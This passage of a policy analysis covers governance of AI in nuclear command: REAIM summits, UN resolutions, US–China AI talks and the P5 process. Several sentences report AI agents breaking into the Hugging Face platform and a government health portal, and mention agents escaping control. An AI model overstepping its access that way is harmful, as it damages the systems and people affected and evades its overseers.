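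The remaining provisions apply to military AI in general and include legal reviews of new systems and oversight by senior officials. The endorsing states also agreed to continue their discussions and to talk to governments outside the group. It is unclear whether that work continues. In 2025 the Trump administration voted against UN talks on military AI, which suggests little enthusiasm, though it might still prefer a forum that the United States runs.

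### From Seoul to Spain

Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint for Action, issued at the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024, repeats the sentence almost unchanged. More than 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint, four of them nuclear-armed: France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later, it accepted narrower wording in a statement with the United States.

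Most of the endorsers gave up nothing by accepting the sentence, because they have no nuclear weapons to control. The main gain is Pakistan's support for a broad standard that three Western allies had written without it. But the Blueprint doesn't require endorsers to report on human control, so Pakistan did not have to explain how its own system works.

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Press reports said that only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its document. France and Britain were among them, but the United States and China were not. The summits had therefore lost the support of the United States, which has the most publicly documented work on AI in nuclear command.

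The REAIM documents and the American declaration also contain many measures that are not about nuclear weapons, and some of these would suit nuclear forces. Training operators to understand a system's limits, for example, is as useful in a missile-warning centre as in a drone unit. The legal promises are harder to apply to nuclear forces. Governments agree that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could use nuclear weapons in accordance with those rules. A promise that targeting software will comply with the law therefore gives nuclear planners little guidance.

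The summits and the declaration have a practical advantage over nuclear diplomacy because they call for companies and academics to take part alongside officials. Su and colleagues think it likely that some contractors or subcontractors in the nuclear weapons business will adopt AI. A supplier might build AI into a component before any diplomat knows about the product, so including suppliers in the discussion could catch problems that ambassadors alone would miss.

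### The General Assembly on military AI

On 24 December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, calling for dialogue that includes companies and outside experts, and for compliance with the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. The UN Secretary-General published his first report on the subject in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a SIPRI chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin.

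A second resolution, 80/58, arranged a meeting in Geneva to discuss that report, proposals for new rules and possible next steps. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, spoke in support of the draft. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

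The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this objection to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. The objection therefore concerns controls on AI in general as well as nuclear weapons, and better drafting of a nuclear text would not remove it.

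According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the meeting on 15–17 June 2026 was the first such gathering under UN auspices, and non-governmental organisations took part alongside member states. It was an "informal exchange", so participants could not negotiate a text. But the agenda was broad enough for a government to raise accidents involving military AI or methods of testing it, topics that have made little progress in nuclear forums.

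### The resolution on AI in nuclear command

Mexico raised the issue of AI and nuclear weapons separately in the General Assembly. It began consultations in July 2025 and submitted a draft resolution in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Kazakhstan and Kiribati were both sites of nuclear tests. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Bolivia and Brazil among the states that joined later.

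The Mexican delegate assured the First Committee, where members debate disarmament before the full Assembly votes, that the draft had no budgetary implications and created no new mechanism or process. According to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the delegate also praised the consultations for a constructive dialogue that the committee generally lacks. The assurance made the draft easier to support, but the lack of a new mechanism meant that the resolution would not set up a group where experts could work out what human control involves.

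The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, though some accounts still use the draft number, L.56. The official version, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), first demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. This applies whether or not the systems use AI. The Assembly cannot enforce the demand.

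The next paragraph goes further than the Blueprint by urging nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that command systems with AI will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The policies should also explain how this works in practice. Governments may then choose to inform other states about their measures, as long as this does not harm national security. The four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT could argue that a request to "nuclear-weapon States" is not addressed to them, although the general demand is.

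Members also stressed the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. The NPT conference six months later was the obvious place to develop them, but it produced none. The Assembly had also put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session.

The resolution's language on human control is broader than the 2022 sentence in one respect, because it covers whole systems rather than actions critical to a decision. But it does not define "control" or "oversight". The resolution mentions intrusion as a weakness of AI systems but does not call on anyone to refrain from attacking command networks, and it proposes no way to report incidents or test software.

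### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly approved it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six voted against and three abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary for a Singaporean research school.

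| State | REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | AI in nuclear command (80/23) | Military AI in general (80/58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Against | Against |
| Russia | Did not endorse | Against | Against |
| China | Did not endorse | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain |
| France | Endorsed | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Britain | Endorsed | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
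| India | Did not endorse | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Pakistan | Endorsed | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Israel | Did not endorse | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Did not endorse | Against | Against |

The other three votes against 80/23 came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Argentina's vote is surprising because in April 2025 it co-sponsored the Stockholm Initiative paper that asked nuclear-weapon states to commit to human control. On the same day as the 80/23 vote, it also joined the United States and Israel in voting against two resolutions on nuclear weapons in the Middle East, so its vote on 80/23 may have had more to do with its alliances than with AI.

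### The reasons they gave

All five nuclear-weapon states have affirmed the principle of human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Their stated objections were to the text and the forum.

France explained the vote for itself, Britain and the United States. In the *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three countries complain that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI and repeat their 2022 pledge, including the words about informing a decision. The United States renewed one of the broadest promises any government has made on human control while voting against a resolution on the subject. The Trump administration was in office by then, so the statement is better evidence of current American policy than the original paper.

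Their complaint has some basis. The sponsors mentioned only benefits that would help with disarmament, such as better verification, and left out uses that a nuclear command might want for itself, such as detecting a faulty sensor before it causes a false alarm. They also included a paragraph on technical flaws that warns of "hallucinations", or plausible outputs that are false. But an unbalanced preamble seems a modest reason to vote against a resolution rather than abstain. The request to publish how human control works may have bothered the three governments more, though they did not say so.

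The sponsors had quoted the Western pledge in the preamble. They attributed the broad version to France and Britain alone, and mentioned the United States only for its narrower statement with China. Quoting a government's own words was a sensible way to seek its support, but it did not work here.

Russia said it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the five nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Those states know their own systems best, but Russia's argument would be stronger if they were holding that discussion. Kimball wrote for the Arms Control Association in September 2026 that they had so far failed to hold sustained talks on how each would put the human-control principle into practice.

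China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to Mennesson and Harjani. Pakistan objected that the text covered only command systems and left out other ways AI affects nuclear risk. It also said the sponsors had overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they disclose. Pakistan's first objection is strong because it had faced Indian missiles near its nuclear command centres a few months earlier, and the resolution would not have covered AI in a conventional missile's guidance system.

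### The subject returns in autumn 2026

The subject came back to the First Committee in 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that on 19 October the Indian representative, Manish Tewari, said AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons. India's own statement of the principle is useful because India had abstained in 2025 and had not endorsed the Blueprint. It is a narrow version of the principle that covers only the decision itself.

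Supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons went further at its first review conference. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a Telugu-language news report from December, reports that 75 states called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned of the dangers of adding AI to command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and the states that attended could agree on firm wording because none of them would have had to carry it out.

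### Breadth or consent

These texts only partly support the theory that a small coalition of willing states can agree on stronger words than a large assembly can. The American declaration fits, since its nuclear sentence disappeared while the United States was gathering support. But more than 60 governments accepted the same sentence in Seoul, and the Assembly's resolution had both the most supporters and the heaviest demands of any text on AI in nuclear command.

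Nuclear-armed states seem to care more about what they have to do afterwards than about how many states take part. The Blueprint lets each government interpret human control for itself, and four of the nine nuclear-armed states endorsed it. The Assembly asked for little more than a meeting in resolution 80/58, and five of the nine did not object. The nuclear resolution included a request that governments publish policies and explain how they work, and none of the nine supported it. The change of government in Washington also affected the voting, so the demands in the texts can't explain every vote.

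Mennesson and Harjani argue that such votes build a norm. They think the nuclear powers opposed a non-binding resolution because they expected it to create standards for their behaviour. On this view, later negotiators can refer to the resolution, and it keeps the subject on the agenda. In a passage quoted by CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the resolution a "major steppingstone" because it moves the debate towards how AI could cause unintended escalation.

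Votes against are weak evidence that governments fear a growing norm, because if votes in favour also show that it is growing, no result could count as failure. The better evidence is that France, Britain and the United States felt they had to restate their pledge while voting no. They evidently did not want to seem opposed to human control, and other governments can hold them to what they said.

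But repeated votes may achieve little. Since 1998, India has sponsored a resolution on reducing nuclear danger that calls on states to take their weapons off high alert. In 2025 it passed by 117 votes to 50 with 11 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Russia and the United States still keep forces on high alert. Mexico's resolution at least started with less opposition, since most states that did not support it abstained.

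These votes may also harden positions. A government that has voted against a text needs a reason to support a similar one later, and its diplomats may find it easier to repeat the old explanation. The vote also put the three Western powers on the same side as Russia and North Korea, on a principle the three had promoted for years. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian think tank, describes rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons as limits on the resolution, and a contested vote makes that divide more visible.

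Britain, France, Russia and the United States share responsibility for this with Mexico and its partners. The First Committee adopted 14 of its 63 texts without a vote in 2025, but these four states requested votes on the AI draft and so chose to put their disagreement on record.

There is little evidence that the vote made any country less flexible. When human control came up at the NPT conference five months later, the only publicly reported objection came from Russia, although France, Britain and the United States had also voted against the Assembly's text. Russia had first called the discussion premature, but by then it was calling the reference to human control unnecessary. Its vote in the Assembly may simply have reflected a position it already held.

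The sponsors of a future resolution could test how firm the other objections are by changing the text. Adding a paragraph on using AI to prevent false alarms would answer the only complaint that France, Britain and the United States have made in public. If the three still voted no, other governments would know that the omission of AI's benefits was not their main objection. A paragraph on AI in conventional attacks near nuclear forces might win over Pakistan, though it could lead India to vote no instead of abstaining. Russia would still object, because it wants talks among the five to come first, and the Assembly cannot provide those by redrafting a resolution.

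## The United States and China

The United States and China can at least ask each other directly what to expect from their software, which they cannot learn from a General Assembly vote. They lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and they could go to war over Taiwan, so their talks are a good test of whether governments that are not like-minded can discuss AI and nuclear risk. Under Joe Biden, they held one round of official AI talks and agreed on one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. Under Donald Trump, they have announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but the published plans do not mention nuclear command.

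### Geneva, Taiwan and Lima

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Fudan University's short history of the talks, they covered AI risks and global governance. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and neither side announced an agreement. Earlier that month, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, had publicly asked China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

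American and Chinese arms control officials held separate talks on nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023. On 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry said it was suspending discussion of another round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. This dispute, which was unrelated to AI, closed the forum where specialists from both countries could most easily have discussed AI in nuclear command.

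Four months later, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement committed China to little, because it required no data, inspections or further meetings. China's arms control officials were still staying away from talks, but its leader was willing to support a principle of nuclear restraint. A dispute over Taiwan can therefore stop specialists from meeting while leaders still agree on something simple.

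### How the sentence came about

Two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, told ChinaTalk how the United States came to promise to restrict AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended such restrictions. McGuire was working at the White House that year and suggested that the United States rule out using AI in these decisions. He remembers Pentagon officials finding the idea weird and asking why anyone would do that. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because the Pentagon "had bigger fish to fry".

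McGuire says the Americans also intended to use their promise to get commitments from China. According to Vaddi, they worked on this for a couple of years and got a statement that was much simpler and narrower than the American original. He considers it a win that both governments' accounts of a meeting contain the same sentence, but he wouldn't call it an agreement.

Both men worked for the American government, which wanted the statement, so they can explain its effort better than China's reasons for accepting. China may already have wanted something similar, since its arms control chief had proposed in January 2022 that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss AI. China may also have liked the shorter wording because it did not cover how Chinese commanders receive warnings or advice.

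The sentence reflects the narrow view of human control, so it does not cover a false warning that leads a person to order a launch. Biden and Xi did not define "control", so a leader who approved a machine's recommendation without looking at the evidence might count as being in control. They also did not mention attacks on command networks. Because the arms control talks were suspended, their officials had no obvious place to discuss what the sentence meant in practice.

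### The road to the September summit

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. This is an easier topic for rivals than their own armed forces, because neither has to admit being part of the problem. By July, officials were planning to meet before Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the meeting would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

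Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before the visit. The Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent and He also handle trade negotiations, so the AI dialogue began with economic officials even though the proposal covered national security.

Trump did not want the talks to produce new controls on AI. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed with him (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control.

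### Comparing the two accounts

The White House published its account on 25 September, and China followed a day later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The next exchange would be "by November 2026", and the two countries would also set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use the new term.

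China did not use the American name for the talks. *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls them the "China-U.S. AI dialogue" and describes a channel for "AI-related incidents". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", a polite way of letting the Americans keep their name while China keeps its own.

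The two names probably cover the same technology, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If officials took the American name literally, they could limit the dialogue to the most advanced models. That would leave out missile-warning software, which is fairly ordinary machine learning.

The two accounts also differ in content. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should prevent its misuse, while the American passage announcing the dialogue mentions neither point. China expected the next round "in November", slightly firmer than the American "by November". A Chinese spokesman also linked the dialogue to a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That link is hard to reconcile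 with the American vote against UN talks on military AI.

Bessent expected the talks to cover AI agents that escape control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, but he did not list nuclear command. Xinhua reported that the two countries' armed forces had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". China listed this outside the eight outcomes and separately from the AI dialogue. Nuclear command might fit better in the memorandum, because military officers are more likely than treasury officials to know how a missile warning reaches a leader, but Xinhua did not say that the memorandum would cover AI.

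### What happened in November

Bessent gave more details about the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the two governments to compare ways of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to share practices for keeping human judgement in command. Like other shared testing, comparing test methods would help more with planning tools than with warning software.

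Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". China uses this phrase to mean steady relations in general, including on trade and drug enforcement, so the plan may not cover nuclear weapons.

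Whether the promised exchange took place depends on what the two governments meant by it. The Korea Times assumed in September that it would be the leaders' own meeting, and Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. In that sense, the exchange took place. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session, where they would have had to compare test methods or define an incident, or whether the incident channel works yet. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel.

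The most specific claim came after the summit, when Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

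The first version would cover a drone choosing a target or software raising an alert level, while the others cover only major actions. An AI agent that broke into a satellite network to collect data might not count as a major action, even if the satellites carried nuclear warnings. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a person can take part in a decision without being able to change it. But Bessent's wording covers conventional and cyber operations, which Biden and Xi left out in 2024 and which may be more likely to start a nuclear crisis.

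Both governments included the 2024 sentence in their accounts, but no written statement after the talks included the 2026 understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, China supports human control of AI in general and does not mention armed forces. China might still accept Bessent's description, since its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should stay under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

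Trump and Xi discussed nuclear weapons at a separate meeting that day with Vladimir Putin. Trump spoke of reducing both the number of weapons and the risk of their use, and Xi called for support for the NPT and every effort to prevent nuclear war, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). In the remarks it quotes, neither leader connected nuclear weapons with AI, which had come up that day at another meeting in the same city.

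### How the incident channel might work

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger for using such a channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Break-ins by AI agents have already occurred. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models took part in the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

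Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one country tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

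A nuclear incident might fail both tests. A company would have no reason to know that a military unit had misread a radar signal, and a false missile alert might cause no damage unless someone acted on it. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks messages about incidents affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. That would require a second route through the armed forces, or technical staff with the authority to alert the White House and Xi's office immediately. Triolo adds that whether the channel survived a tense period would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

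### The Brookings–Tsinghua papers

Unofficial talks have gone further than the governments have. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit, participants Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals that deal directly with nuclear command. The Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, published in The Straits Times, says the dialogue helps inform official discussions, though neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

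Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Software could still carry out such an attack once a person had ordered it. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack would have only minutes to work out whether its rival had intended the attack.

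Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and health care. The first red line largely repeats Biden and Xi's 2024 statement. The second would add command networks, which that statement left out, and is close enough to Sisson's rule that officials could start from either.

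Both proposals would still let a president or general order an attack, as would any ban on attacks that AI initiates. But they would make it clearer that a government is responsible for any attack it admits to ordering, and would give officials a reason to check which of their systems can act without approval.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries might otherwise use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. Bessent's comments after Shenzhen illustrate this problem, since he described one understanding in several ways in one interview. Officials could test a definition on a simple case, such as a commander who has 30 seconds to approve a software-generated list of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start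 or worsen a war, and that they should develop these first. Scenarios would also suit a Track 2 dialogue, because participants can invent the command systems involved.

His last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. Suppose one country's defensive software automatically responds to suspicious activity on its network, and the other country reads the response as an attack. The first government could call to say that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. The second might then wait before retaliating. But Chinese officials refused American calls on an existing military line during the 2023 dispute over a suspected spy balloon, so a new line would help only if officials were willing to answer it.

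### Lonergan on confidence-building

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, treats the September agreements in War on the Rocks (2026) as confidence-building measures that could help two rivals avoid a war neither wants. She says they should not be judged as arms control because they do not restrain AI development, change which country is ahead, or include any means of verification or enforcement.

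She argues that both countries see AI as a source of military advantage but fear how it could affect nuclear decisions. Arms control would require them to give up some of that advantage before they know which military uses matter most, and they would struggle to detect cheating. An incident channel avoids most of these problems because a government can report an accident without slowing its AI programme.

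Lonergan cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries during American military operations against Iran in spring 2026. If this is accurate, the danger came from bad information reaching people who still controlled the decision. The 2024 statement would therefore not have helped, but a quick call to check the report might have.

Her historical evidence comes from the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. They agreed on rules for naval encounters in 1972 and opened nuclear risk-reduction centres under a 1987 agreement. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. These steps show that hostile governments can cooperate on accidents and can extend an existing channel to cover new technologies. But the first hotline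 followed a crisis that frightened both leaders. Trump and Xi have agreed to a hotline without such a crisis, which may be why they have been slow to describe how it will work.

She also sees weaknesses in voluntary measures. A government can easily abandon them, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. Officials may also come to value the talks for their own sake and lose interest in their purpose. Lonergan thinks a commitment can be useful even when it is ignored, because departures from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning. This works better for a communication channel than for a pledge, because the United States would notice if China stopped answering calls but not if China let software take over part of a nuclear decision.

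### What a bilateral channel does well

The main advantage of talks between the United States and China is that they involve the right two governments. American and Chinese companies build many of the world's most advanced AI systems, and the two countries' armed forces could meet in a war over Taiwan. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese command network, an explanation from the United States might reassure Xi, while one from Britain or Switzerland would not. A direct channel would also help if a third country or a criminal group made an attack look like the work of one of the two governments, because the accused government could quickly deny responsibility.

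Two governments can also move faster than a large conference. Trump and Xi agreed to start talks in May 2026 and had announced a dialogue and an incident channel by September, while the NPT's preparatory committee will not meet until 2028. Their pace has been uneven, though, with more than two years between the Geneva talks and the next reported round.

Leaders also have an authority that diplomats lack, which matters especially in China. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States in a crisis until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Trump and Xi could shorten the delay by approving a standard first message in advance. An officer could then tell the other side that an event was unintended without waiting for anyone to draft a reply. In a fast crisis, such a message would be more useful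 than another general statement on human control.

Other bodies can also take up language that two leaders agree on. The General Assembly and the Stockholm Initiative both cited the 2024 sentence on human control in their own texts. But a narrow sentence can make it harder to ask for a broader commitment, because China can say it has already endorsed human control.

### Taiwan, chips and trade

The same leaders can stop the talks for reasons unrelated to AI. China suspended arms control talks in 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan, and Taiwan is still the most likely cause of another break. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. If Trump approved a large arms sale to the island, China could suspend the AI dialogue too.

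Technology disputes are a more constant source of friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The meeting still went ahead, and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety. This suggests that both governments can keep the AI dialogue separate from the chip dispute, at least while they are trying to improve relations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce now runs only until 10 January 2027, so they may soon have to keep the two separate under worse conditions.

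McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both wary of cooperating. His view fits what the two governments have chosen so far. Notifying each other of accidents and comparing tests before release would not decide who wins the AI race, but explaining how AI supports a nuclear warning system might reveal a weakness.

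### Whether the dialogue will reach nuclear weapons

The Trump administration may never put nuclear command on the dialogue's agenda. Bessent, who has been its main public voice, has concentrated on dangerous models and non-state groups. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry handles both AI and nuclear weapons, so its officials could easily raise the two together. In Washington, the White House, State Department and Pentagon share responsibility, and each could leave the subject to another. A civilian dialogue would still be worthwhile, since hackers could use a commercial model to attack a command network. But neither government would learn from it how the other checks a missile warning.

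Even if a dialogue did cover nuclear command, neither side could verify the other's answers, for the same reasons that other agreements on nuclear software can't be verified. Officials could start instead with matters they can observe, such as whether and how quickly the other side answers a test message on the incident channel. Regular tests would also show whether anyone is on duty at night.

Seven other nuclear-armed states are not part of the bilateral talks. None of them would receive a message through the new channel, even if an incident began with an American or Chinese AI agent and spread to their systems. Washington and Beijing could agree to inform any other country that an incident affects, which would take little effort and would not require them to share their discussions.

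Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could ask their armed forces to include AI incidents in the planned memorandum on crisis communication, which would assign the subject to people who work with nuclear forces. The two leaders could also publish identical texts of the Shenzhen understanding in both countries. If China declined, the United States would learn that what Bessent described was less firm than an agreement.

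## The five nuclear-weapon states, and the United States and Russia

A dialogue between Washington and Beijing leaves out Russia, which has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads. Russia does take part in the P5 process, the regular meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states. These meetings have continued despite the war in Ukraine, but the five have not discussed AI in any organised way. Direct talks between the United States and Russia on nuclear weapons have largely stopped.

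### How the P5 process works

In February 2008, Britain's defence secretary proposed a meeting of the five, and they met in London on 3–4 September 2009, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). They discussed how to verify disarmament, share definitions of nuclear terms and respond to nuclear accidents. The next conference was in Paris in 2011, and the following one was in Washington. The chair still rotates among the five governments, normally after about a year.

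The chair convenes the meetings, but the five work by consensus. Thomas Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, writes in *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025) that disputes over timing, venue, agenda and the rank of participants have long given the five an excuse to avoid closer contact. Under-secretaries and deputy foreign ministers used to attend, but since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 the five have sent officials two levels lower. Experts also meet on narrower subjects. For example, China led a group that wrote a glossary of nuclear terms.

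The five wanted the process to show other NPT members that they took their disarmament obligations seriously, but those members cannot attend its meetings. Some members called it a "cartel" that protects a nuclear monopoly, though Countryman says most welcomed it. The five have made some effort to include others. In 2021 they decided to submit the second edition of their glossary to the NPT conference, and they planned meetings with the Stockholm Initiative and the NPDI.

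A French contribution to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* argues that most of the work must stay confidential so that the five can talk openly about sensitive matters. This is a good reason for secrecy about command systems, but it leaves outsiders with very little to judge. For example, China's press release on a 2024 meeting in Dubai says that the five had a "candid discussion" of their nuclear doctrines and agreed that it was timely, but not what they learned.

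### The 2018 halt and the 2022 statement

The process depends heavily on relations among its members. It came to a standstill in 2018 after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned in England. Williams holds the Russian government responsible for the poisoning, which led to the death of a British citizen. The five approved a new joint roadmap in Beijing in January 2019.

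The five states' best-known achievement is the statement of 3 January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used in the 1980s. According to Countryman, each of the five insisted on adding text that diluted the original sentence. In the full version, the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), they also say that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes and promise to strengthen their own measures against "unauthorized or unintended use". That promise could apply to faulty warning software, although the statement does not mention AI.

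Less than two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its nuclear threats during the war made the statement look insincere. The New Agenda Coalition had already warned that risk-reduction measures with no direct link to disarmament only encourage "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely".

Western governments then refused to conduct "business as usual" with Russia, but lower-ranking officials from the five states kept meeting to discuss nuclear doctrines and risk reduction. Countryman wrote in March 2025 that these meetings had been the only meaningful contacts between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts since the invasion. Some participants told him that the lower-ranking officials often had more substantive discussions than their superiors.

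### AI on the official agenda

The United States tried to bring AI into the process as part of risk reduction. In March 2023 Alexandra Bell, a State Department official, said that irresponsible use of AI "to inform or support nuclear operations" raised serious concerns. Her wording covers warning and advice as well as the decision to launch. Williams, who cites the speech, thought that some of the five states were not ready to discuss such sensitive topics.

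A year later the five had failed to agree even on a general declaration that humans should remain responsible for nuclear decisions. Outside experts reported this in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), a summary of an unofficial meeting that the centre helped to organise. The experts thought governments were holding back because of secrecy, competition and a belief that the technology was immature. Some governments denied that there were any risks.

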